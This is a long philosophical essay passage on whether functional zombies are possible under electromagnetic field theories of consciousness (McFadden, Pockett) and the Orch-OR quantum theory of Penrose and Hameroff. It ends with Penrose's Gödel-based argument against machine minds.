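Fields are attractive mainly because they seem to solve the binding problem. When Anna looks up from the dentist's chair, separate groups of neurons respond to the colour, outline and movement of the dentist's glove, but she sees one blue glove coming towards her. McFadden argues that neurons can't bring this information together the way experience requires. He compares them with an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs, but they may have changed by the time it appears, and a single bit can't encode two. A neuron similarly reduces all its inputs to one rate of firing. McFadden calls this integration in time, and thinks experience needs integration in space, with all the information present together, which only fields provide. For example, gravity at your feet combines the pull of the whole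 planet, and a thousand people in different places can pick up the same television programme from one transmitter.

McFadden (2002), in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, imagines a network of people like Block's. The network processes an "impossible triangle", a drawing of a solid object whose corners could not fit together, and the last person announces the result. It gives the same report you would, but nobody in it sees the whole triangle or finds it puzzling. McFadden thinks a network of neurons would not see the whole triangle either, and that the percept exists only in the field. So when he first defended the theory, he described something very close to a functional zombie and treated it as an argument in the theory's favour.

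The argument proves less than he wants. An electromagnetic field at one point and moment can be described by a few numbers, and countless arrangements of charges would produce the same ones. A phone recovers a television programme from changes in the field over time, not from a single instant. A reading at one point therefore loses information about the field's sources, much as the output of an AND gate loses information about its inputs. The whole field holds more information, spread over space, but so does the whole population of neurons.

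McFadden could answer that the field is one continuous thing, whereas neurons are many. But he also says that the universe has only one electromagnetic field, and Anna and her dentist don't share their experiences. He would explain this by saying that brain fields fade quickly with distance. He gives a similar explanation for split-brain patients, who seem to have two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between their hemispheres, although each skull still contains a single field. He says the field can't carry information between the hemispheres without synchronised neurons to relay it. This is reasonable, but it makes the unity of consciousness depend on connections between neurons, which he had argued could not supply it.

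### McFadden's loop

In McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory, neurons alter the brain's electromagnetic field when they fire, the field combines their effects, and the combined field influences other neurons. Suppose Anna's bad tooth sets a group of neurons firing in step. Their disturbances reinforce one another and alter the field, which already carries the effects of other synchronised groups, perhaps including one that is active because the dentist has just asked where it hurts. The waves add where they are in step and cancel where they are not, so the resulting field depends on both the pain and the question. McFadden regards this interference as a form of analogue computation.

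Neurons generate the field, and the field in turn changes how neurons fire. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold. The membrane contains many voltage-gated ion channels, pores that open or close as the voltage changes. McFadden estimates that the brain's field induces between a few microvolts and about one millivolt across membranes. Since the membrane voltage varies over a range of about 130 millivolts, he reckons that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is close enough to its threshold for the field to make a difference. Opening one channel may be enough to make such a neuron fire, and laboratory experiments on ephaptic coupling, the influence of electric fields on firing, support the idea that weak fields can affect whether a neuron fires. If some of the affected neurons help to control speech, the field can lead Anna to tell the dentist which tooth hurts.

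McFadden estimates that the brain's electromagnetic field carries about a trillion bits of information per second, compared with about 40 in conscious thought, so he needs a way to identify the conscious part. He defines consciousness as the component of the field that "is downloaded to motor neurons" and can therefore communicate its state to the outside world. The field can influence motor neurons indirectly, by acting on the areas of the cortex that prepare speech or on those that store memories for the person to report later. In *The Electromagnetic Will* (2021), McFadden adds that most actions begin in a separate, non-conscious stream of neurons that the field does not influence.

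McFadden defines consciousness as awareness that can talk, so by definition it affects what people say. "Awareness" is his word for what complex information in a field feels like from the inside, and his definition does not guarantee that this experience affects speech. In the 2002 paper, a field that never influences any neuron may still have awareness, but it is "mute", a ghost in the machine. In 2020, however, he wrote that awareness is meaningless unless it can communicate.

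McFadden also concedes that the field's information processing is "logically consistent with a system that lacks awareness". To connect processing with awareness, he borrows Chalmers's principle that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He then proposes that the rich, unified kind of experience accompanies information in a field, but not the same information in the separate particles of a circuit. A copy that did the field's processing by other means could therefore lack this kind of experience.

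### Pockett's patterns and what they do

Pockett identifies each sensory experience with a three-dimensional pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field, so the sound of a click is one pattern and the smell of bread is another. A pattern is conscious because of its shape, not its influence on anything else. In 2012 she proposed that conscious patterns have a negative layer near the surface of the cortex and two positive layers beneath it, separated by a neutral one. *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (Pockett, 2017) reports that later recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys only partly fitted this proposal. The negative layer extended deeper than she had predicted, and nearly all of the positive charge was in the lowest layers.

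McFadden uses a thought experiment to explain how his theory differs from Pockett's. Suppose engineers could record the exact field that accompanies seeing a red apple, and a transmitter could recreate it inside another person's head. On McFadden's theory, this person would report an apple only if the field influenced their neurons. On Pockett's theory, he suggests, the experience might exist without any such influence, and might even belong to the transmitter. Pockett herself says that fields produced by hardware would be just as conscious as similar fields produced by brains, and suggests making them with beams of radiation that interfere "in a remote location". If this worked, an experience of a click could occur in an empty corner of a laboratory with no brain or behaviour attached to it, which would be the reverse of a functional zombie.

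People often describe Pockett as an epiphenomenalist. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2012), she treats conscious experience as a passenger that accompanies mental processes. But in her 2000 book she argued that the field could make neurons fire and so cause behaviour. Two years later she raised an objection to her own argument. The field's patterns weaken with the cube of distance and disappear within a few millimetres, so they can't reach the neurons that start most movements. If consciousness directly causes voluntary action, as nearly everybody assumes, it can't be these patterns.

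Pockett thought for a while that the objection might be fatal, but by 2012 she had decided that the assumption was wrong. Part of her evidence comes from a team led by Michel Desmurget, which stimulated the brains of awake patients during surgery. When the team stimulated the parietal cortex strongly, patients believed they had moved, although no muscle had moved. When the team stimulated the premotor region, patients moved but firmly denied it. Pockett concludes that the brain starts movements without consciousness and that people infer afterwards that they intended them.

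In the 2017 paper, Pockett still gives the field a small causal role. She holds that the field patterns can act on the neurons that generated them, "as indeed they must" if people are to report having experiences at all. Ordinary unconscious processes then carry the effect to the muscles. On this account, the field in Anna's sensory cortex is an earlier cause of the words "my tooth hurts", not the immediate one.

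The experiment Pockett most wants to see also depends on this. A surgeon would place an electrode in a patient's brain and inject just enough current to cancel the field that a click produces, while the synapses worked normally. The experimenter would then ask whether the patient had heard the click. If the field had no effects, the patient would say yes even if the experience were gone. So the experiment can support Pockett's theory only if the field influences the answer. Anyone who calls her an epiphenomenalist should at least mention the 2017 paper.

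### A neuron just short of its threshold

If the field had no effects, as a purely epiphenomenal field theory holds, functional zombies would be easy to make. Somebody could replace Anna's neurons with chips that exchanged the same signals and ignored all fields. The copy would behave exactly as she does, but it would feel nothing unless the chips happened to produce the right field. If the field does act on neurons, as McFadden and the later Pockett both hold, the same copy will not behave exactly as Anna does.

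For example, suppose signals from its neighbours bring a neuron in one of Anna's speech areas to 0.3 millivolts below its threshold. The field adds 0.5 millivolts, which is well within McFadden's range. The neuron is now 0.2 millivolts above the threshold, so it fires and helps to start the sentence "my tooth hurts". A chip that gets the same signals but isn't affected by the field stays 0.3 millivolts below the threshold and doesn't fire. One missing spike might make no difference. But the same thing would happen wherever the field determined whether a neuron fired, and before long the copy would say something Anna wouldn't have said, or say nothing. It would not be a functional duplicate, so it would not be a functional zombie.

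Now suppose each chip has one more input. A processor calculates the effect the field would have had at that chip's place in the brain and sends the result to the chip. The chip adds the 0.5 millivolts to its total, passes the threshold and fires when the neuron would have fired. The copy complains of toothache at the same moment as Anna and for parallel reasons, but it uses arithmetic in place of her brain's field, so McFadden's theory implies that the copy isn't conscious.

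The processor's task is laborious but not mysterious. Electrical signals in the brain are slow enough for a simple approximation to work. If currents I₁, I₂ and so on flow into the fluid at distances r₁, r₂ and so on from a given point, and the fluid has the same conductivity σ everywhere, the voltage at that point is

V = (1/4πσ) × (I₁/r₁ + I₂/r₂ + …)

Currents that flow out of the fluid count as negative. Real brain tissue does not conduct evenly, so a computer would have to divide it into small blocks and solve the equations numerically, with smaller blocks giving smaller errors. The answer need not be exact, since the chip in the example would also have fired at a calculated value of 0.4 millivolts. Chalmers's point about noise applies here too, because the copy only has to do something that Anna's own brain might have done.

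McFadden accepts the principle in a simpler case. He says a conventional computer could use Maxwell's equations, the classical laws of electromagnetism, to work out how iron filings will settle around a magnet. He adds that the magnet's field solves the problem all at once, in space, whereas the computer solves it step by step. He also says his theory requires only classical fields. He thinks quantum chance might sometimes determine whether an ion channel opens, but the theory doesn't depend on this, and a copy could imitate it with random numbers.

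McFadden's theory permits functional zombies in principle, although no present machine is one. He doubts that conventional computers could match humans, because he believes general intelligence requires the brain's electromagnetic field. But if the field affects behaviour only by changing the voltages across membranes, a processor that supplies the same changes would produce the same behaviour without the field.

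One might object that the processor stores the field as a list of numbers, which aren't real components. Engineers could avoid this objection by giving each block of tissue its own small circuit, which would pass its voltage to neighbouring circuits. The copy would then match Anna's functional organisation down to the level of the blocks. The chips would also give off stray fields, which on McFadden's 2002 view might have some mute awareness. This does little to answer the reductio, because that awareness would play no part in what the copy said about its tooth.

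Pockett's theory also implies that functional zombies are possible. In *What are Conscious Sensations?*, Pockett (2023) rejects the idea that a machine has experiences as long as it performs the brain's computations. She points out that a beginner could write a program that types "I feel hot" whenever a thermostat registers a high temperature, and that few people would believe it. She uses the example to argue that nobody could test whether such a machine was conscious. But if an experience is identical to a field pattern, a machine that performs all the brain's computations without producing the pattern doesn't have the experience.

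The two theories differ again if the engineers add a generator that produces all of Anna's field patterns inside the copy's head but has no effect on the chips, which still control all of the copy's behavior. On Pockett's theory, the copy now feels Anna's toothache, although the pain plays no part in causing its complaints. On McFadden's, the copy is still not conscious and has at most an awareness that can't affect what it says.

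### What a conscious machine would need

McFadden (2025) argues in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* that present computers lack consciousness because engineers carefully prevent components from disturbing one another through their fields, which would make circuits unreliable. Evolution had no designers to prevent this interference. McFadden argues that, as brains grew and neurons became more crowded, natural selection suppressed the field's influence where it did harm and strengthened it where it helped, which produced the non-conscious and conscious minds.

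He therefore proposes a hybrid of a digital computer and a field computer, in an outline that he calls "very sketchy". It has three layers:

- A digital layer of logic gates and neural networks does conventional processing. It also generates electromagnetic fields and responds to them.
- A field layer combines these fields by interference, using parts such as resonators, waveguides and antennas built into the circuits.
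- An interaction layer feeds the result back to the logic gates, perhaps through transistors that are sensitive to fields.

The feedback is essential because without it, nothing in the machine would respond to the field. McFadden admits that the design has serious problems. Outside signals could disrupt the field, so the machine would need shielding and error correction, and nobody knows how such a machine would learn. He also leaves open whether it would need a body.

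As evidence that a machine can make use of fields, McFadden cites a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described in 1996. Thompson's group used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can connect in different ways. They started with random configurations and repeatedly selected those that were better at telling two tones apart. After about 5,000 generations, the chip did this efficiently with only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no wires joining them to the rest of the circuit, but the circuit failed if the researchers disconnected them. McFadden reports that the group thought the most likely explanation was electromagnetic coupling between components.

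His account of the chip has varied. In his 2020 paper, he wrote that the chip worked best at night, and that the researchers realised it had evolved to exploit the radio they listened to while they worked. In his 2025 paper, he returns to coupling between the chip's own parts. The difference matters because a chip that relies on an outside radio is a poor model of a brain that uses a field it generates itself.

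On either account, the experiment suggests that a circuit can come to depend on influences that its wiring diagram leaves out. A copy of the wiring alone would fail, like the copy of Anna that ignores fields. But the experiment gives no reason to think that only a field could distinguish the two tones. Conventional circuits can do so, and so could a simulation that included the coupling.

McFadden proposed a more direct test of his theory. Computer X would generate a field, and computer Y would take in the information carried by the field. He predicted that Y would be conscious and X would not, though he set aside the "thorny issue" of how anyone would detect this. The experimenters could also switch off the field and send Y the same values through a cable from X. Y would then give the same answers, including any about its experiences, but the theory implies that it would no longer be conscious.

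## Orchestrated objective reduction, the quantum theory of Penrose and Hameroff

McFadden's theory allows for functional zombies because a computer can calculate a classical electromagnetic field. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff link experience to a physical process whose results, Penrose believes, no computer can calculate. If he is right, an engineer who replaced that process with a computer would get a copy that didn't behave like the original.

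In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum events in the brain, but he didn't know where in a neuron they could occur. Hameroff had been studying microtubules, the protein tubes that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. In *Orch OR*, Hameroff recalls that he thought of microtubules as molecular computers but couldn't say why their computing should produce experience, until somebody suggested he read Penrose's book. In the mid-1990s they published a joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR.

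### Superposition and collapse

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two locations instead of having one definite location. Physicists describe it with a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each location. As long as nobody measures the particle, the wavefunction changes smoothly and predictably according to Schrödinger's equation. A measurement finds the particle in only one location, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. The wavefunction then no longer includes the other location, a change physicists call collapse, or reduction.

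The two rules seem incompatible. A measuring device is made of particles, so Schrödinger's equation should apply to it too, leaving it in a superposition of showing one result and showing the other. Schrödinger illustrated this with a cat in a box that dies if a radioactive atom decays. Under his equation, the cat ends up in a superposition of dead and alive. Some physicists answer that the wavefunction only represents what an observer knows, and others that each alternative happens in its own world. Penrose thinks that collapse is a real physical event that occurs whether or not anyone is looking, and he calls it objective reduction.

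His rule for when it occurs relies on gravity. According to Einstein, mass curves space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places puts space-time itself into a superposition of two slightly different shapes. Penrose holds that such a state is unstable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already proposed a similar rule, and Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give it as

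τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time the superposition lasts, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If the object is in two places, E_G is the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. More mass or a wider separation generally makes E_G larger and the collapse quicker. A single isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, whereas a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. A crystal ten micrometres across, displaced by about the width of an atomic nucleus, should stay in superposition for seconds or minutes. As with radioactive decay, any particular collapse may come earlier or later than the average.

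### From collapse to a firing neuron

Microtubules are hollow tubes 25 nanometres wide, built from a protein called tubulin. They act as scaffolding in cells and as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. In its cell body and dendrites, the branches that receive signals, the microtubules are short, stable and cross-linked into networks. Hameroff and Penrose think this makes them suitable for processing information. They suggest that the electrons in each tubulin can be in either of two states, which could stand for 0 and 1. A tubulin in a superposition of both would be a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer.

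Suppose signals from Anna's bad tooth reach the dendrites of neurons in her cortex and set the states of the tubulins there. Many of these tubulins then enter a shared superposition, which extends across neighbouring neurons and remains isolated from the rest of the cell. It evolves according to Schrödinger's equation, and this evolution is a kind of quantum computation. The superposition involves more and more mass until it reaches Penrose's threshold and collapses into one definite pattern of tubulin states. At that moment, according to the theory, Anna feels pain. The pattern then influences which neurons fire, and eventually she tells the dentist that her tooth hurts.

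If microtubules didn't influence when neurons fire, the collapse would have no effect on what Anna says. In the standard model, a neuron fires at a nearly fixed voltage. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings by Naundorf and colleagues from the cortex of awake animals, in which this threshold varied considerably from one spike to the next, and they suggest that microtubules cause some of the variation. The recordings don't show that microtubules are responsible, however, and ordinary changes in a neuron's ion channels might also move the threshold. Penrose (1996), replying to critics, proposes another route, in which a single collapse changes the strength of many synapses at once.

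In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose estimate how much of the brain would have to take part. Nearly all of a tubulin's mass is in its atomic nuclei. If its electrons shift by a nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus moves by a few millionths of a nanometre, about its own width. The self-energy for a single nucleus of mass m and radius a is then roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, or about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, or some 400 trillion nuclei, which they put at roughly 20 billion tubulins. If one in a thousand of the tubulins in each neuron took part, the superposition would have to cover about 20,000 neurons.

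Hameroff and Penrose chose 25 milliseconds because it corresponds to 40 collapses per second, the frequency of a brain rhythm that often accompanies consciousness. A collapse after half a second would need only about a billion tubulins. Critics doubt that a superposition could survive in a warm brain for even a small fraction of these times. The review therefore adds a version in which each superposition lasts only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Two microtubule oscillations of about ten million cycles per second, differing by 40 cycles per second, would produce a beat of 40 per second, like two violins slightly out of tune. The conscious moments would follow this beat. But because a shorter τ requires a larger E_G, this version needs about a billion neurons. They describe all these numbers as extremely rough.

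E_G, at 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, is about a trillion times smaller than the energy of a molecule's random thermal motion, so one might also wonder how it could affect a neuron. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts, and that the chemistry of the cell supplies the energy for whatever happens next.

### Why a collapse is supposed to be an experience

On this theory, every objective reduction involves a tiny element of "proto-consciousness". Most reductions happen because a superposition becomes entangled with the air or other matter around it. These collapses are random, and the experience that goes with them has no information or meaning. A conscious moment like one of Anna's requires an orchestrated collapse, in which the superposition carries organised information and stays isolated from its surroundings until it reaches the threshold. Hameroff and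 Penrose think that consciousness consists of collapses, whereas some early quantum theorists thought that conscious observers cause them.

They give several reasons for this identification. Experience may come in separate moments, as collapses do. A collapse covers the whole superposition at once, however many neurons it extends over, which might explain why Anna has one experience rather than thousands. A collapse also turns several possibilities into one. When people look at the drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces, the theory allows that both interpretations exist unconsciously in superposition until a collapse makes one conscious.

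These parallels are suggestive, but none explains why a collapse should feel like anything. The review treats proto-conscious experience as a basic feature of nature, perhaps comparable to mass or electric charge, so the connection between collapse and experience is a postulate. This leaves the theory clearly open to the reductio. A collapse selects a pattern that affects the firing of Anna's neurons, and this role can be described without mentioning collapse. If something else could make the same selections, it could fill the role without the experience. Whether anything else could make them depends on how the outcome of a collapse is selected.

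### Penrose's four viewpoints

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose distinguishes four views about computers and awareness, which a review in Plus describes as ranging from "hard AI" to religious mysticism:

- **A.** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B.** The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer can simulate any physical activity, but the simulation doesn't produce awareness by itself.
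- **C.** The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate that activity properly.
- **D.** Awareness can't be explained in physical, computational or any other scientific terms.

A digital simulation of Anna would have her toothache on view A. On view B, it would say everything she says but feel nothing, so it would be a functional zombie if the program's stored numbers count as components. View C rules out such a simulation. View D doesn't settle the matter.

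Searle holds B and Penrose holds C, and they describe their disagreement in much the same way. In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) accepts "Weak AI", the view that computers can simulate minds just as they simulate weather or the flow of money. He notes that Penrose rejects even this. Penrose (1990), summarising his first book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, rejects both strong AI, which is roughly view A, and Searle's position. He finds the Chinese room persuasive against simple programs but not against the enormously complicated ones that consciousness might require. He calls Searle's belief that a brain could be simulated without experience "a tenable position, but not a very helpful one". If brains and computers both carry out algorithms, he asks, why do only brains have experiences?

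That is a fair question for Searle, who answers that brains have the right causal powers. Penrose answers that the two do different things. The outward signs of consciousness, he writes, "could never even be properly simulated by mere computation".

Penrose believes that the physics of collapse contains something noncomputable, and that human understanding makes use of it. He does not mean that the brain breaks the laws of physics or that its behaviour follows no rule, since a rule can be exact and still be noncomputable. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. If all programs were numbered, a lamp could follow the rule of flashing green on day n if program n eventually stops and red if it doesn't. The colour for each day would be definite, but no computer could predict the whole sequence. Penrose's main argument,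 which relies on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, is highly contested.

If Penrose is right, a digital functional zombie of a human being is impossible. The engineers could model all of Anna's neurons, and even her microtubules, but the program would sometimes select a pattern that the real physics would not have selected. In a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* quoted in *Between The Motion And The Act* (Maudlin, 1995), Penrose says that a computer-controlled robot's "actual lack of consciousness ought ultimately to reveal itself" under long enough questioning. He is therefore denying the second step of the reductio, and his claim is more ambitious than the doubts of Cao and Godfrey-Smith about exact copies. They think that other materials would probably introduce errors, whereas he thinks that no computer, however large and however long it ran, could do everything Anna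 does.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin separates two claims in view C. The first is that no computer can simulate what goes on inside the brain, and the second is that no computer can match what the person says and does. Maudlin imagines a mathematician whose brain checks all the infinitely many whole numbers to see whether each is the sum of four squares. No computer could copy that process, but a computer could still give the same answer, "yes", by proving it another way. So the first claim could be true and the second false, in which case Anna could have a behavioural duplicate without experience. Its internal workings would not parallel hers, and it would be much less useful for the reductio. Penrose needs the second claim to exclude such a duplicate.

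His view also gives less reason to rule out zombies of simpler animals. Hameroff and Penrose speculate that tiny worms with about 300 neurons were conscious some 540 million years ago, with conscious moments that took up to a minute to build. They add that genuine understanding, which requires noncomputability, became an advantage only much later. If nothing in a worm's behaviour depends on noncomputable physics, a computer could presumably behave like the worm without having its experiences.

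A conscious artificial person remains possible on view C. Penrose thinks a properly intelligent machine would have to be conscious and use the same noncomputable physics as the brain, so he would rather not call it a computer, or even a machine. A zombie of this kind would need a noncomputable process that made the same selections as the orchestrated collapses in Anna's brain but was not itself an orchestrated collapse. Penrose thinks noncomputable processes are likely to be found at the boundary between quantum and classical physics, so he has some reason to doubt that engineers would find a substitute elsewhere.

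### If collapses are random or computable

The reply to the reductio therefore depends on noncomputability, which is one of the least secure parts of the theory. Standard quantum mechanics treats the outcome of a collapse as random. The 2014 review says only that objective reduction "could act" to select states by some noncomputational new physics, and nobody has written down the law for this selection. Penrose needs new physics because he believes that current quantum physics is computable, as a review of *Shadows of the Mind* in the London Review of Books points out. In his 1996 reply, Penrose says that the proposal closest to his own, by Diósi and three other physicists, makes collapse entirely random. He sees no essential conflict between their scheme and his, and he calls his reasons for expecting noncomputability "far from conclusive". He also expects the noncomputability to lie mainly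 in which state the collapse produces, not in when it happens.

If the selection is random after all, a classical computer can imitate it. The program stores the amplitudes of the alternatives and updates them according to Schrödinger's equation. At the time of collapse, it squares their sizes to get probabilities and draws a random number. If two patterns have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the program selects the first pattern whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.36. It won't always select the pattern that Anna's brain would have selected, but by Chalmers's point about noise, it doesn't have to. If the selection follows some computable rule instead, the program can apply that rule without random numbers.

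Maudlin describes such a simulation of Penrose's own brain. The program would contain a quantum description of every particle and a rule for random collapses. The programmers would feed a mathematical question into the simulated auditory nerves and translate the resulting signals to the simulated voice box back into English. Maudlin sees no reason why the answers should differ in kind from Penrose's. This seems correct if collapses are random. But the program would contain only numbers that represent a superposition of tubulins, not the superposition itself or its orchestrated collapse. According to Orch-OR, the program would therefore not have the experiences it described, and functional zombies would be possible again.

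The simulation would be extraordinarily slow. Three qubits have eight combinations of 0 and 1, so the program has to store eight amplitudes, and each further qubit doubles the number. With 300 qubits there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. With 20 billion, one for each tubulin in the review's estimate, the number of amplitudes has about six billion digits. The program could save memory by working through the possible histories of the computation one at a time, but it would then take an absurdly long time.

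A defender of Orch-OR could say that this makes the zombie impossible in practice, and perhaps under the laws of nature if we count the limited size and lifetime of the observable universe. But this would be an odd reply for Penrose, who claimed that computers can't do what the brain does even with unlimited time and memory. The reply also assumes that a copy has to track every tubulin. A neuron affects other neurons and muscles only through its firing and synaptic strengths, so a copy would have to reproduce only the pattern of these, with roughly the right probabilities. How hard that would be depends on whether the brain gains much from quantum computing.

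A quantum computer would give the engineers a quicker way to build the zombie. It would perform the same quantum computation as Anna's microtubules and take no longer. At the end of each step, a measuring device would read out the qubits before they reached Penrose's threshold by themselves, and the device's mass would cause the collapse. Hameroff and Penrose say that a superposition entangled with its surroundings in this way collapses randomly and "without non-computable aspects or cognition". But if the collapses in Anna's brain are also random, the computer would produce its results with the same probabilities as her brain. It could supply those results to artificial neurons at the right moments, and the resulting person would complain of toothache as Anna does but have only scattered fragments of proto-experience.

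Hameroff and Penrose might extend the theory to cover this machine by counting a collapse as orchestrated whenever the qubits carry organised information, even if a measuring device triggers it. But they would then have to give up the requirement of isolation, which they introduced largely because contact with the surroundings would swamp any noncomputable influence on the outcome. If there is no such influence, isolated and unisolated collapses select outcomes in the same way, and it is hard to say why only the isolated ones should be conscious.

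### Zombies on autopilot

The 2014 review seems to concede that functional zombies are possible. In listing the unexplained features of consciousness, Hameroff and Penrose say that evolution could have made us "full-time non-conscious 'zombies'" that did complicated things on autopilot. They believe that much of what people do already happens on autopilot. Anna, for example, may drive to the dentist while worrying about the bill and remember nothing of the road. In Hameroff's model, a zone of synchronised activity moves around the brain, and whatever the brain does outside that zone is unconscious.

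But the sentence says only that evolution could have produced creatures that did complicated things without experience, not that any of them would have matched a conscious person in every respect. A species of unconscious drivers might never have discussed the mystery of consciousness or proved a theorem. On Penrose's view, it could not have had genuine understanding, because that requires noncomputable collapses, which these creatures would lack. The reductio depends on a being that says everything Anna says about her pain, for parallel reasons. A person can accept that lifelong autopilots are possible and still deny that such a being is possible, as Penrose does.

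The same applies to the review's claim that microtubules probably perform useful quantum computations throughout biology without ever reaching the threshold for a conscious collapse. This gives unconscious processing a larger role than most neuroscientists would accept, but if collapse is noncomputable, some tasks still require conscious processing.

### Wiest's denial of zombies

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest defends Orch-OR with less reliance on Penrose's physics. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) says that the central hypothesis, that experience depends on the collapse of a collective quantum state in the brain, can be separated from both noncomputability and the connection with gravity. He thinks the best reason to believe this hypothesis is that it explains the unity of experience.

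Wiest argues that a classical system is never more than its parts. A tornado is a pattern of air molecules, each responding to its neighbours, and anyone who knew what all the molecules were doing could predict the wind without mentioning the tornado. The same would be true of a brain made of classical neurons. But experiments on entangled particles give results that no account of separate parts with purely local influences can explain, so Wiest concludes that an entangled state is a real whole. He also postulates that matter has a mental side as well as a physical one, and proposes that when a suitably organised entangled state collapses, its mental side is a single unified experience.

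He then considers the objection that the same quantum behaviour might have occurred without any experience. He answers that this kind of zombie is impossible, because "in our universe, a physical system without a mental property is impossible", just as nothing physical can lack a position in space. Suppose somebody made a full physical duplicate of Anna, with the same microtubules in the same entangled state, collapsing in the same way. According to Wiest, the duplicate would have to feel her toothache. He grants that people may still be able to conceive of one that doesn't, but he thinks this reflects our incomplete knowledge and matters little to science. (He makes these remarks while defending a larger claim, that conscious states have causal powers of their own.)

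Wiest's denial follows from a postulate, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the postulate. Even if we accept the postulate, it rules out only zombies that share the brain's unified quantum state, and the zombies in the reductio don't. A digital simulation of Anna stores amplitudes in the memory of a classical machine, which by Wiest's own argument contains no whole of the right kind. The elementary mental properties of its transistors would remain separate, and the machine would not have a toothache. Since Wiest treats noncomputability as optional, he also can't rely on it to show that the simulation would behave differently from Anna.

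Wiest argues that quantum brains have practical advantages. For example, a standard classical model of memory with 100 artificial neurons can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum version could store exponentially more. But a digital copy of a brain need not use that model, since it can keep its records in ordinary computer storage. It could also reproduce the correlations between entangled particles. Distant particles can't produce these correlations through ordinary local influences, but a program can calculate the state of the whole brain in one place and send each simulated neuron its result. Without the advantages Wiest describes, the copy might be slower or larger than a brain, but that is no reason to think it would say anything different.

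A quantum computer is a harder case for him. He says that collapses outside living things are typically random and incoherent, so the accompanying experiences mean nothing. But a machine whose qubits reproduced the organisation of Anna's microtubules would not be typical, and he could accept that it felt her toothache. A conventional computer that calculated the same quantum state as a list of numbers would give the dentist the same answers but feel no pain.

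## Could a digital computer match human behaviour in full?

The most familiar candidate for a functional zombie is a robot controlled by a digital computer simulation of a person's brain. If no digital computer could behave as Anna does, such a robot could not be her functional duplicate, and a defender of Orch-OR or of a field theory could reject the second step of the reductio, at least for digital duplicates.

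Penrose denies that any algorithm could match human behaviour, while McFadden denies only that conventional computers could. Searle thinks a computer could match it but that this would not show the machine had experiences, so nothing a computer does could count against his view. McFadden's claim is in effect a forecast, which the performance of real machines can support or undermine. Penrose has a mathematical argument that is supposed to hold however well machines perform.

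### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, a true sentence that F can't prove. This sentence, called the Gödel sentence of F, is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. In the early 1960s the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that, because we can see that such sentences are true, our minds are not machines.

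Penrose revived the argument in a form that goes back to Turing and concerns computer programs. Some programs stop and others run for ever. In Searle's examples, a search for a number larger than 8 stops at 9, but a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers never stops. Let A be a program for showing that other programs never stop. Given two numbers, q and n, it searches for a proof that program q will run for ever on input n, and it stops only if it finds one. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that whenever it stops, program q really does run for ever. The argument then goes like this:

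1. Number all the programs that take a single number as input: C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on.
2. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends only on n, so it must be somewhere in the list. Call it Cₖ. For every n, A(n, n) is then the same computation as Cₖ(n).
3. Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as Cₖ(k).
4. If this computation stopped, A would have shown that it never stops. Since A is sound, that can't happen, so Cₖ(k) never stops.
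5. A can't establish this, because it would have to stop to do so. But we have just established it.

Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A can't show. Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't discover truths using an algorithm they could know to be sound.

Few of his critics dispute that conclusion, but most think it doesn't undermine the case for artificial intelligence. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a formal system can follow most of this reasoning too. It can prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but it can't prove that it is consistent. If our own reasoning were a sound formal system, we should expect to be in the same position. We might well fail to recognise the system as consistent if somebody showed it to us, since it might be as complicated as a brain.

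In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose answers that we could check the system piece by piece. We would see that each axiom was true, and he finds it implausible that we rely on rules of inference that we would doubt if we examined them. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain has no tidy list of axioms. It takes in a statement, processes it and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

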